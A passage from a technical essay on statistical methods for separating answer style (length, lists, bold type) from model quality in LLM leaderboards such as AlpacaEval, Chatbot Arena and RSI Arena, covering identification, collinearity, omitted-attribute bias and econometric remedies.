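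Length control looks worse for other models' concise answers. For Llama 3 70B it gives a win rate of 26%, but people preferred the concise answers to length-matched references only 7% of the time. The two methods measure slightly different things, since length control estimates how the model would do if it wrote as much as the baseline, while AdapAlpaca shortens the reference. Even so, a gap this large suggests that length control can give terse answers too high a win rate.

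Matching by length is also imprecise, because a 40-word answer and a 190-word answer fall in the same band. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers won only 30% of human votes against references by the same model, perhaps because the answers were even shorter than the shortest references, which averaged 146 words. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing to a word limit may also change a reference's quality.

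AdapAlpaca gives a rough idea of how much of a training gain comes from length. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lengthened the average answer of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 from 184 words to 267. The model's win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, so most of the gain remained when answer lengths were matched.

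An analyst can match existing comparisons on length by discarding pairs whose answers differ too much in length. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did this with AlpacaEval's instructions and three newer judges, keeping only answers within 25% of the baseline's length. The paper also tried a logistic adjustment. Before correction, all three judges put Qwen3-235B ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. After correction, the winner depended on the judge and the method. Qwen3-Next-80B stayed ahead of the larger Qwen3-235B with every judge and both methods, although its answers were longer. Both corrections are easy to run, and a ranking that holds under only one deserves little confidence.

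### When nearly all the answers are long

Since GPT-4 Turbo wrote all five sets of AdapAlpaca references, they also serve as a test of the regression. Hu and colleagues scored each set against the usual baseline, whose answers averaged 364 words:

| Average length in words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
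| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The adjustment works fairly well up to about 700 words, but in the last row it suddenly subtracts 31 points. Very long answers may be somewhat worse, but the raw win rate fell by only about 4 points from the row above.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) report nearly the reverse in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. After preference training, a small Mistral model's answers averaged 7,506 characters, more than five times their earlier length. Adjusting for length lowered its win rate against GPT-4o only from 18.5% to 18.4%.

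Length may really have done little for that model. But if its answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, tanh(d/s) is almost always close to 1, and the regression has very little information to separate the effect of length from the model's strength. It may then remove far too much for length or almost nothing. A length-controlled score is most trustworthy for a model whose answers are sometimes longer than the baseline's and sometimes shorter.

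### From judges to human votes

The same form of regression is easy to apply to human votes, and Dubois and colleagues suggest using it in preference training as well. AlpacaEval can estimate a length coefficient for each model because every model answers the same 805 instructions against the same opponent. Arena has no such common test, so it uses a simpler regression with a single length coefficient for all models and no difficulty term.

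The justification for adjusting AlpacaEval's win rates for length applies less well to an arena. AlpacaEval's judge is a substitute for human raters, so any difference between its preferences and theirs is an error. That argument supports removing only the part of its preference for length that people don't share, which appears to be small, given the figures of 68% and 64%. Removing all of it needs a further reason, such as stopping developers from exploiting it. An arena's votes are already human preferences, and there is no outside standard for judging the voters' preference for length excessive.

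### Use since 2024

According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the AlpacaEval leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, so it has no models from 2025 or 2026. Its highest score, 86.5%, belongs to an entry designed to game the judge.

Researchers still use the method. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the same kind of regression to translations and estimates that it needs about 400 items per comparison. Other researchers use the same instructions without the regression. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) prompts a newer judge not to prefer an answer merely for being longer, and reports raw win rates.

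Scores from different set-ups are not comparable, even when they have the same name. Tsai and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge and a different baseline, note that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena applies only to the original judge and baseline. They also warn that the standard error the software prints beside a length-controlled win rate measures only how precisely the regression fits. In their runs it was at most 0.26 points, while the standard error of the raw win rate, which accounts for the limited number of instructions, was as high as 1.9 points. A one-point lead in length-controlled win rate could therefore easily be due to chance.

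## Checking whether the data can separate style from model quality

A style coefficient can mislead even when the analyst has perfectly measured every attribute that affects votes. If a model nearly always writes long answers, the votes on its answers contain little information about how it would do with short ones. AlpacaEval's length correction therefore becomes unreliable for very wordy models, and arenas have the same problem. A coefficient is *identified* if only one value is compatible with the data and the assumptions. Software usually prints a coefficient even when it isn't identified, so the analyst has to check.

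### Why the split can be arbitrary

Suppose each model m has a constant style s_m, such as an answer length that never varies, and the regression uses raw differences. The log-odds that A beats B are

β_A − β_B + γ(s_A − s_B)

Now choose any number c, add it to γ, and subtract c × s_m from each β_m. The log-odds become

(β_A − c s_A) − (β_B − c s_B) + (γ + c)(s_A − s_B)

The strengths contribute −c s_A + c s_B and the style term contributes c s_A − c s_B, so the terms in c cancel. The predicted probabilities and the loss therefore stay the same. This holds for any c, so even an unlimited number of votes would not favour one value of γ over another.

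In this invented example, three models always write answers of the same length, and C's strength is the zero point:

| Model | Length in tokens | Strength if γ = 0 | Strength if γ = 0.2 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 400 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Under both columns, A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time, and A beats C 65% of the time. But A's rating is 104 points above C's in the first column and 69 points below it in the second.

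An extra constraint can force a single answer. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, a 2026 survey, notes that attributes that never change can always be absorbed into the strengths unless the analyst adds one. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) requires the strengths to be uncorrelated with the attributes. If the strengths above must also sum to zero, this constraint gives γ = 0.118 and leaves the three models within 11 points of one another. It attributes the entire association between length and strength across models to length, so if the best models also happen to write the most, it removes their advantage, even though nothing in the votes supports doing so.

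### Where the style coefficient comes from

Real models vary their answers. Let d be the amount by which an answer exceeds its model's usual length s_m. The log-odds can then be written as

(β_A + γ s_A) − (β_B + γ s_B) + γ(d_A − d_B)

The first two terms are the models' strengths at their usual lengths, and by the argument above they cannot identify γ. Only the last term can, so the regression estimates γ from variation within each model's own answers and then uses it to adjust for differences between models. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows that the constant part of an attribute can be moved into the strengths in this way for rankings of any number of competitors.

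An adjusted ranking therefore assumes that 100 extra tokens affect preferences equally whether they come from a model that is being unusually wordy or from one that always writes more. This assumption is especially doubtful for loading time, which Scale AI includes in its adjustment. Much of the variation in loading time within one model may come from busy servers, while much of the gap between a reasoning model and an ordinary one comes from the reasoning. A coefficient estimated largely from server delays may be wrong for that gap.

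It also affects precision. The variance of A's adjusted lead is approximately

variance of the lead at usual styles + (s_A − s_B)² × variance of γ

Suppose γ has a standard error of 0.10 and the two models' usual response lengths differ by two standard deviations. Then the second term alone gives the adjusted lead a standard error of about 35 rating points, even if the analyst knows the raw lead exactly.

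An analyst can test identification for a single attribute by adding up the style differences around a loop of votes. In the example, A minus B is 200 tokens, B minus C is 300, and C minus A is −500, so the sum is zero. If every loop sums to zero, including loops made of two votes on the same pair, the attribute cannot be separated from model strength. For several attributes at once, *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) requires that, after the analyst sets one model's strength to zero, no column in the regression is a weighted sum of the others.

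### Dividing by the sum

Arena divides each difference by the sum of the two counts. With the same constant lengths, the differences become 0.2, 0.6 and −0.714, which sum to 0.086 instead of zero. The regression therefore has a unique solution, although the models' answers are no more varied than before.

A small change in the win rates can greatly change the solution. For the model to fit all three pairs, γ × 0.086 must equal the sum of the observed log-odds around the loop. With the win rates above, that sum is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0, so γ is 0. If A beat C 63.4% of the time instead of 64.6%, the sum would be 0.05 and γ would be 0.58. A's adjusted lead over C would then fall from 104 points to 23. This 1.2 percentage point change in the win rate is smaller than the standard error for 1,000 votes. It could also occur because C's strengths suit it to playing A, for reasons unrelated to length.

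The log ratio is nearly interchangeable with Arena's measure when two answers are similar in length. But the log ratios around this loop sum to exactly zero, so using them would leave γ unidentified. In such data, the apparent effect of length comes entirely from the choice of formula. An analyst can check for this by refitting with the log ratio and seeing whether the coefficient's interval becomes much wider.

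A penalty on large coefficients can hide the problem in the same way, because it always selects one solution. *RSI Arena* uses such a penalty, but its votes provide well over a hundred times as much information about the length coefficient as the penalty does, so the penalty has almost no effect on that estimate.

### Attributes that rise and fall together

Long answers tend to have more lists and more bold text, which makes it hard to assign credit among the three. The usual diagnostic is the *variance inflation factor*. The analyst regresses one style column on all the other columns, including those for the models, and records R², the share of its variance that they explain. Then

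inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

If the other columns explain 80% of the variation in length, the variance inflation factor is 5. Compared with a dataset where length is unrelated to the other columns, the length coefficient's standard error is 2.2 times as large, and 1,000 votes are as informative about the coefficient as 200 would be there. Regressing length on the model columns alone shows how much of the problem comes from some models consistently producing longer responses than others.

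The model coefficients can be estimated much more precisely than the style coefficients. Suppose length and bold type have a correlation of 0.9, and that each coefficient would have a standard error of 0.05 if they were unrelated. The correlation raises each standard error to 0.115, but the standard error of their sum is only 0.051, because when the fit overestimates the effect of length, it underestimates the effect of bold type. For a model one standard deviation above its rivals on both attributes, the adjustment depends on the sum of the coefficients and has a standard error of 9 rating points. For a model that writes long answers with little bold type, the adjustment depends on the difference between the coefficients and has a standard error of 39 points. Collinearity is therefore mainly a problem for models with unusual combinations of attributes.

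Refitting the regression with some attributes left out shows which models' ranks depend heavily on the choice of attributes. When LMSYS left out length in 2024, 16 of the 20 models it listed stayed within two places of their fully adjusted rank, and the same number did so when it left out formatting instead. One exception was the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which ranked 14th after adjustment for length alone, 8th after adjustment for formatting alone and 11th after adjustment for both. Claude 3 Opus moved in almost the same way. The adjusted ranks of such models are less trustworthy, but a rank that stays stable could still be wrong if every version of the regression omits the same important attribute.

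### A small arena with wide intervals

*RSI Arena* shows how imprecise style coefficients can be. In this October 2026 experiment, ten AI agents each trained a language model from the same starting point. Visitors then compared these models with one another and with NVIDIA's trained version. In a second stage, the agents retrained their models using the votes, and visitors compared them again. The ratings used 795 votes from the first stage and 1,096 from the second.

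| Votes (95% intervals in brackets) | Length | List items | Headings | Bold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | 0.679 |
| Stage 2 | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) | 0.726 |
| Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.323 |

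*RSI Arena* reports that Stage 2 voters gave more weight to length and none to bold type, but the intervals are too wide to establish either change. The length coefficient rose by 0.225, with a standard error of about 0.13 for the difference, and the bold type coefficient fell by nearly the same amount with nearly the same standard error. Arena's length coefficient lies inside both intervals, so the data don't show that these voters cared more or less about length than Arena's voters did.

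The sums in the last column hardly changed between the two stages. A model one standard deviation ahead of its rivals on all four attributes would gain 118 rating points in Stage 1 and 126 in Stage 2. When attributes are correlated, we expect the total to be fairly stable even though the share credited to each attribute is not. Arena's total is less than half as large, but the units differ because each site scales the attributes by its own spread.

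More votes would reduce the standard error of the Stage 1 length coefficient, but slowly. Cutting it from 0.10 to 0.01 would take about a hundred times as many votes, or roughly 80,000.

The imprecision affects the experiment's main result. In Stage 2, NVIDIA's model led the best agent-trained model, made by GPT-6 Astra, by 93 points before adjustment and trailed it by 7 afterward. *RSI Arena* calls the two "level". But if the errors in the two ratings are independent, the 95% interval for the 7-point gap extends about 60 points in each direction, so the votes don't show which model is better or that the two are equally good.

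### Overlap between the models' styles

To compare two models at equal length, the analyst needs votes in which the model that usually writes less wrote at least as much as its rival. In the earlier worked example, A's answer was shorter in 200 of the 1,000 battles, and the standard error of A's adjusted lead was 14 rating points. With the same win rates but only 50 such battles, the standard error would be 25 points. With 10 it would be 56, and with none the lead would not be identified. In a large arena, other pairs of models help estimate γ, but only if length has the same effect for them.

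A useful check is therefore to count, for each pair of models, how often each wrote the longer answer. In Stage 1 of *RSI Arena*, the median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 61 tokens, while two other models had medians of about 520. Its length-adjusted rating, 207 points below NVIDIA's, was largely an extrapolation. After retraining, its median answer was 508 tokens and the adjusted gap was only 35 points, though its score on capability benchmarks had barely improved. If the Stage 1 adjustment had fully accounted for length, longer answers alone would not have narrowed the gap. The new answers may have been more complete, or the assumed curve for the effect of length may have been wrong for very short answers, but answer lengths in Stage 1 overlapped too little to tell.

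Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which votes reveal the causal effects of an answer's features:

- *Consistency*: the recorded vote is the one this rater would give to this prompt and pair of answers.
- *Unconfoundedness*: nothing unmeasured affects both which texts a rater sees and how the rater votes.
- *Positivity*: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of occurring.

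Almost no two votes concern the same texts, so positivity can't realistically hold for whole answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features captures everything about the texts that matters to raters, and require positivity only for combinations of those features. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A regression can work with less overlap if its assumed form is correct, but then the result depends on that form.

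To test the effect of poor overlap, they also simulated preferences that depended on two features of real answers, truthfulness and instruction following. They trained reward models on data in which the two features were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on examples where the features were negatively correlated fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Good predictions on held-out votes are therefore weak evidence that a regression has separated style from model strength. In the three-model example, the two opposite rankings would predict held-out votes equally well.

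Unconfoundedness is also hard to satisfy in arenas, because visitors write their own prompts. In a second simulation, some raters cared about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and each group wrote prompts that suited its concern. When prompts matched concerns perfectly, all the reward models scored just under 55% on combinations of concern and prompt type they had never seen, barely better than guessing.

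### One coefficient for every task

Arena's regression assumes that a style attribute has the same effect for all prompts, models and users. To test this for prompts, an analyst can add a second length column that equals the length difference for one kind of prompt and zero for the rest. Its coefficient estimates how much the effect of length differs between that kind of prompt and the rest.

Search is the clearest case in which the assumption failed. Arena exempted its search leaderboard from style control in August 2025, describing this as the default "while we study search specific style effects". Its changelog shows no return to style control by 26 October 2026, 14 months later.

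A shortage of votes is probably not the reason. Arena's search leaderboard had 247,944 votes on 22 models by February 2026. If lengths overlapped about as much as in *RSI Arena*, those votes would give a separate length coefficient with a standard error of about 0.006. Choosing the attributes is harder. Miroyan and colleagues found that voters favoured answers that cited technology sites, community platforms and social media, and disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia. The type of source is partly presentation and partly quality of evidence, and the four attributes used for ordinary chat don't measure it.

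Excluding web-search battles can remove a large share of a small arena's votes. *RSI Arena* followed Arena in excluding them from its ratings, which removed 496 of its 1,291 accepted Stage 1 votes.

Estimating separate coefficients for each model, as in AlpacaEval, would relax the assumption further. But in Stage 1 of *RSI Arena*, each model had only about 145 of the votes used in the ratings, so its own length coefficient would have a standard error of roughly 0.24, or 42 rating points per standard deviation of length. Adding coefficients for every task and user as well could leave too few votes to identify them all. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) restores identification by assuming that only a few of the attributes affect the outcome. That sparsity assumption may be reasonable for a long list of speculative attributes, but it is harder to defend for differences in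 taste, which could be small and widespread.

### Rankings for individual users

Even a precisely estimated average can be a poor guide when users differ. Suppose 60% of users choose a wordy model over a terse one 80% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 20% of the time. The wordy model wins 56% of all votes and leads by 42 points overall, but it leads by 241 points in the first group and trails by 241 in the second. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single Bradley–Terry score can systematically misrepresent users in this way, and uses social choice theory to design leaderboards that account for different groups.

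In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried to measure how much individual users' rankings differ. They took the 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 battles each, ranked up to 20 models from each user's votes, and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average rank correlation was 0.04 when the rankings were computed with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo, which updates ratings after each vote. They conclude that the overall ranking fails to capture most users' preferences.

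Much of that disagreement could be noise. These users asked 59 different questions on average, which gives each of 20 models about six battles. A rating based on six battles has a standard error of at least 140 points. If the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points (an invented figure), even users with identical tastes would produce rankings that correlated with the true one at only about 0.6. For a user with 25 battles, the correlation would be about 0.4.

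The difference between 0.04 and 0.43 is another reason for caution, since both came from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but with so few battles, some models will win or lose every time, leaving their Bradley–Terry strengths with no finite estimate. Elo avoids this problem because it moves each rating only a limited distance from its starting value. A better test would split each user's votes in half and rank the models separately on each half. If a user's two rankings agreed with each other much more than with other users' rankings, the differences between users would be real. The analyst would still need to add style terms to learn whether those differences came from taste in presentation or from the kinds of questions each user asks.

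## Estimating the bias from attributes left out

*Omitted-attribute bias* is the error in a measured attribute's coefficient when an unmeasured attribute affects the vote and is correlated with the measured one. For example, if the regression has no measure of completeness, the length coefficient includes part of the reward for completeness, even if it is precisely estimated.

Collecting more votes doesn't reduce the bias from attributes left out. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated LLM judges with known biases and fitted a model that left the biases out. The model's 95% intervals for win probabilities contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36% with 10,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

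### Impact times imbalance

The bias is easiest to derive for a linear regression. Suppose raters recorded how strongly they preferred A's answer to B's as a number y, which depends on the difference in length, z, and the difference in completeness, q:

y = β + γz + λq + noise

The analyst hasn't measured q. But completeness varies with length, so a second regression could predict it:

q = a + dz + remainder

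The remainder is uncorrelated with z. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = (β + λa) + (γ + λd)z + (noise + λ × remainder)

A regression without q therefore estimates γ + λd instead of γ. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) describes the bias, λd, as the missing variable's "impact times its imbalance". The impact λ is the reward for a unit of completeness, and the imbalance d is how much more complete an answer tends to be when it is one unit longer. If either is zero, the length coefficient is unbiased. A's estimated lead also changes, by λa, where a is A's advantage in completeness when the two answers are equally long.

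In Arena's first style-adjusted ranking, leaving out length raised the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111. Dividing this rise of 0.080 by the impact, which is length's coefficient of 0.249, gives an imbalance of about 0.32. This means an answer with one standard deviation more lists was about a third of a standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar answer.

### Missing substance

In the pairwise model, the log-odds that A wins replace y. In the earlier battles between A and B, A's answer was longer 80% of the time, and the fit gave β = 0.323 and γ = 0.524. Suppose that completeness differs by 0.5z and that each unit of this difference adds 0.8 to the log-odds. The bias in γ is then impact times imbalance, or 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the effect of length itself is 0.524 − 0.4 = 0.124.

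| A's answer | Log-odds if only length matters | Log-odds if completeness matters too | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.323 + 0.524 = 0.847 | 0.323 + 0.124 + 0.4 = 0.847 | 70% |
| Shorter | 0.323 − 0.524 = −0.201 | 0.323 − 0.124 − 0.4 = −0.201 | 45% |

The two explanations predict the same win rates, so the votes fit both equally well.

The average of z is 0.6, so the length term lowers A's log-odds by an average of 0.6 × 0.524 = 0.314, or 55 rating points. Of these, 42 are a reward for completeness and only 13 are a reward for length. If the adjustment removed only the 13, A's lead would be about 98 points instead of 56.

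This over-correction applies to every wordy model, thorough or not. A thorough model loses credit for its completeness, and a model that pads its answers to the same length loses just as many points, although it never earned any for completeness. Their order doesn't change, but both fall relative to models that write less.

If the only thing missing is substance that increases with length, we can put limits on the error. A's lead is 56 points if none of the length coefficient reflects substance, 83 if half of it does, and 111 if all of it does. For real models, the adjusted and unadjusted ratings roughly give these limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 102 points with Arena's adjustment and by 177 without it. If half of what the adjustment removed was substance, a fairer estimate of the lead is about 140 points.

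Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested a similar correction on answers of known quality. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some, independently of quality. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, a ranking that didn't correct for elaboration found only half of the five best answers, however many comparisons it used, while the corrected ranking found 82%. In simulations, the benefit shrank when quality and style were correlated, and the correction began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. It also made results worse on two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar. The thresholds don't carry over to arenas, because Xu and colleagues gave every answer its own quality score, but the results show that the harm from over-correction can outweigh the benefit of removing style.

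### Missing style

An unmeasured style attribute can have the opposite effect and leave the appeal of a model's style in its coefficient. Suppose A's answers are always half a unit warmer than B's, and each unit of warmth adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. The length coefficient is correct because the warmth gap doesn't vary with length. But A's coefficient includes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for warmth, which accounts for 26 of its 56 points. Again, the votes would look exactly the same if all 56 points came from substance.

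Omitting warmth biases the ranking less when warmth increases with length. The length coefficient then includes the reward for warmth, so adjusting for length removes both effects, although both are counted as length. This works only if warmth increases with length at the same rate between models as it does among each model's own answers. If a terse model is unusually warm, the effect of that extra warmth stays in the model's own coefficient.

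The limits of 56 and 111 points therefore hold only if no style attribute is missing. If A is both more thorough and warmer than B, the two errors partly cancel, and the published lead could be too high or too low.

### Attributes unrelated to style

Omitting an attribute with no imbalance doesn't bias the other coefficients in a linear regression, but it can shrink them in a logistic regression. Suppose A has a true lead of 1 in log-odds, or 174 rating points. Luck in getting facts right, unrelated to length or anything else in the regression, adds 2 to A's log-odds in half the battles and subtracts 2 in the other half. A wins 95% of the first half and 27% of the second, or 61% overall. A 61% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 0.45 in log-odds, or 78 points.

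Statisticians call this *non-collapsibility*. The 61% is A's correct overall win rate, so the estimate of total appeal has no error. The 174 points are A's lead when the luck is equal, and the coefficient shrinks when the regression averages over luck. Style coefficients shrink for the same reason, so an unmeasured attribute that affects votes but is unrelated to length will make length look less important than it is.

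Non-collapsibility makes it harder to interpret how coefficients change when an analyst adds an attribute. Adding it may remove omitted-attribute bias and also move every coefficient further from zero. In the earlier version of the A–B example where each model's response was longer half the time, adding length raised A's lead from 52.5 points to 56, even though there was no bias to remove. Comparing predicted win rates, averaged over the same battles, avoids most of this confusion. If leaving out the attribute shrinks the coefficients by about the same factor for every model, the ranking doesn't change.

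### OSCAR and position bias

Liu and colleagues studied non-collapsibility in LLM judges that prefer whichever answer appears first. Analysts who combine several judges into one ranking often estimate each judge's *sensitivity*, which is how strongly its choices respond to a difference in quality. They may then drop judges with low sensitivity as unreliable. OSCAR is a Bradley–Terry model that also includes each judge's preferences about position, length and answers from its own model family.

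Let g be a judge's sensitivity, x the difference in quality and b the judge's preference for the first position. The judge chooses the better answer with probability σ(gx + b) when it comes first and σ(gx − b) when it comes second. Showing each pair in both orders makes position unrelated to quality, and averaging the results removes the advantage of being first. But the averaged log-odds rise more slowly with quality. When the answers are nearly equal, their slope is

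g × (1 − D²), where D = tanh(b/2)

D is the probability of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of choosing the second. For a judge that picks the first 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the estimated sensitivity is 36% of the true value. This is because the slope of the logistic curve is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but 0.09 when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.09/0.25 is 0.36.

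Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on a dataset with 18 judges. They estimated the position preferences and the competing models' scores from 594 questions, then estimated each judge's sensitivity from 198 other questions, with and without position in the regression. The ratio of the two sensitivity estimates was usable for 15 judges. Fourteen of those had a higher sensitivity with position included, and the ratios averaged 1.03 times the predicted 1 − D², with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.08.

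This confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the adjusted figure is a judge's true sensitivity. Suppose a judge picks the first answer half the time without comparing the two, and compares them properly the rest of the time. For nearly equal answers, the regression without position gives about 50% of the sensitivity the judge has when it compares, and the regression with position gives about 67%. Both estimates are too low, but their ratio is still 0.75, exactly 1 − D². Adjustment also doesn't work for every judge. One of the three excluded judges chose the first answer in more than 99% of matched comparisons, and its adjusted sensitivity was zero.

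Some outside evidence supports the adjustment. On MT-Bench, including position moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, which matched the ranking from human votes. But that comparison covered only six models, and the other four were already in the right order.

Position matters much less in human votes. In the Arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, the left and right answers won almost equally often, so D is about 0.01 in size and the shrinkage is negligible. Differences in taste and unmeasured correctness influence human votes much more than position does, and they can shrink coefficients in the same way.

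Liu and colleagues also derive a general formula for small omitted effects. If ε contains the coefficients of the missing attributes, then

shift in the fitted coefficients ≈ H⁻¹Bε

B measures how the missing attributes vary with the included ones, and H measures how the included ones vary with one another. Both weight each comparison by p(1 − p), so nearly certain outcomes get little weight. H⁻¹B estimates the imbalance by weighted regression, and ε is the impact. Liu and colleagues prove the formula for models' scores and judges' sensitivities, but the same derivation applies to an arena's model and style coefficients. Showing every pair in both orders makes the position entries of B zero, so the formula leaves out the shrinkage by 1 − D², which is a smaller, second-order effect.

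Adding the missing attribute to the regression doesn't always solve the problem, as Liu and colleagues prove for judges that favour models from their own family. Suppose two developers each have one competing model and one judge. If the models are equally good and the judges are impartial, each model wins half the time. Each would also win half the time if the first model were better by 1 in log-odds and both judges favoured the second by the same amount. An impartial judge would choose the first model 50% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. A judge from a third developer can distinguish the two cases, as long as it favours neither model. Human votes may offer no equivalent of that judge, because if nearly all voters like warm answers, hardly any votes show what someone indifferent to warmth would choose.

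### Fixed effects, boundaries and natural experiments

Economists who use hedonic pricing have long faced the same problem, since houses near good schools also tend to be in pleasant neighbourhoods. They usually look for variation in one attribute that is unrelated to the attributes left out.

*Product fixed effects* give each product its own coefficient, so the regression compares a product only with itself. *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (Nguyen, 2026) analysed more than 800,000 searches on a shopping site. Across all products, looking different from the other results did not predict clicks. But the same product got more clicks when no close look-alike appeared on the page. The increase was about 5% of the chance of a click at random.

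The model coefficients in a style-adjusted ranking already act as fixed effects, so they keep constant traits such as A's warmth out of the length coefficient. An economist estimating an attribute's price can ignore the fixed effects afterwards, but an arena publishes them as its ranking, which therefore still includes the warmth. Fixed effects also don't help with completeness, because it varies from one answer to the next.

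A separate coefficient for each *answer* would account for all the attributes left out, but an answer's style never changes, so the effect of style could not be separated from that of quality. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of LLM judgments, where every value of the style coefficient fitted equally well. Showing the same content in two styles made it possible to separate the two effects.

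An intermediate approach uses the randomness in how chatbots write. Given the same prompt, a model might produce a longer answer one time and a shorter one the next. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose recording at least one answer that the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely it was relative to the one shown. An arena could do this by sampling extra answers from the same model version. The method would remove confounding by the user and the prompt. But Athey and colleagues define a feature's effect to include everything that varies with it in the system's output, so if a model's longer answers are more complete, the estimated effect of length would still include the effect of completeness.

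*Boundary comparisons* compare cases on either side of an administrative line. Black (1999), in *Do Better Schools Matter?*, compared Massachusetts houses near the lines that decide which elementary school a child attends. Houses on opposite sides have nearly the same neighbourhood and the same taxes, but different schools. In the working-paper version, Black (1997) found that 5% higher test scores raised prices by about 2.1%, or $3,948 for an average house. The abstract gives 2.5%, about half the estimate from an ordinary hedonic regression. Black dropped lines that followed major roads to check that the lines didn't also divide neighbourhoods. Black also found smaller effects for houses with one or two bedrooms, where fewer children are likely to live.

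For votes, a boundary would be a rule that abruptly changes how answers are presented. For example, if a site hid everything after 500 words behind a button, answers of 495 and 505 words should be about equally complete but would look different. The comparison would need many votes near the cut-off and models whose answer lengths aren't tuned to it. It would also measure only the effect of hiding text, not the effect of length in general. The length bands in AdapAlpaca don't fit this design because the presentation doesn't change at the edge of a band.

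*Natural experiments* use an outside event that changes the attribute. Chay and Greenstone (2005), in *Does air quality matter?*, studied the US Clean Air Act, which imposed strict rules on polluters in counties where particulates exceeded a federal limit. They used a county's regulatory status as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects house prices only through pollution. A 10% reduction in particulates raised house values by about 2% to 3.5%, and the cleaner air that followed the mid-1970s rules was associated with a $45 billion increase in the regulated counties' housing values between 1970 and 1980. Ordinary regressions were much less stable and sometimes implied that dirtier air raised prices, which could happen if busy local industry raises both pollution and wages. Fixed effects didn't reliably correct this.

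A change in a chatbot's hidden instructions could serve as an instrument for style, as Athey and colleagues suggest for friendliness. Suppose a developer tells a model to use less bold type. If the average amount falls by 0.8 standard deviations and the model's log-odds of winning fall by 0.04, the estimated effect of bold type is about 0.05 per standard deviation. The analyst needs votes from before and after the change, on the same underlying model. The instruction must also not change the content, which is plausible for bold type but not for brevity. Dubois and colleagues varied length in a similar way by asking models to be concise or verbose, but an LLM judge rather than people compared the answers.

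### How large would the missing attribute have to be?

When none of these remedies is available, an analyst can calculate how strong a missing attribute would have to be to change the conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett's *robustness value* (RV) does this for a linear regression, using only a coefficient's t-value and the degrees of freedom:

f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

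A linear regression on the 1,000 A–B battles gives the length coefficient a t-value of 6.8, so f is 0.214 and the robustness value is 0.19. If a missing attribute explains less than 19% of the remaining variation in length and less than 19% of that in votes, it can't account for the whole length coefficient. With 100,000 battles in the same proportions, the t-value would be ten times as large, but the robustness value would still be 0.19.

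But completeness may be tied to length much more closely than that. In Lin's examination answers, length and score had correlations of 0.6 to 0.7, so one explained 36% to 49% of the variation in the other. If completeness were tied to length that strongly, it would need to explain only 5% to 8% of the remaining variation in votes to account for the entire length coefficient. A robustness value is therefore useful only alongside evidence about how substance and length are related.

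Missing style calls for a different calculation. Analysts often add a few attributes and, if the ranking hardly changes, conclude that nothing important is missing. Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, shows why this can mislead. A poor control leaves the coefficient stable because it explains little of the outcome. Adding a count of emoji, for example, might leave every rating unchanged even if tone has a large effect. The change in the coefficient is informative only in proportion to the change in the regression's R². Oster's simplest formula, applied to A's lead, is

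corrected lead = L₁ − (L₀ − L₁) × (R²max − R²₁) / (R²₁ − R²₀)

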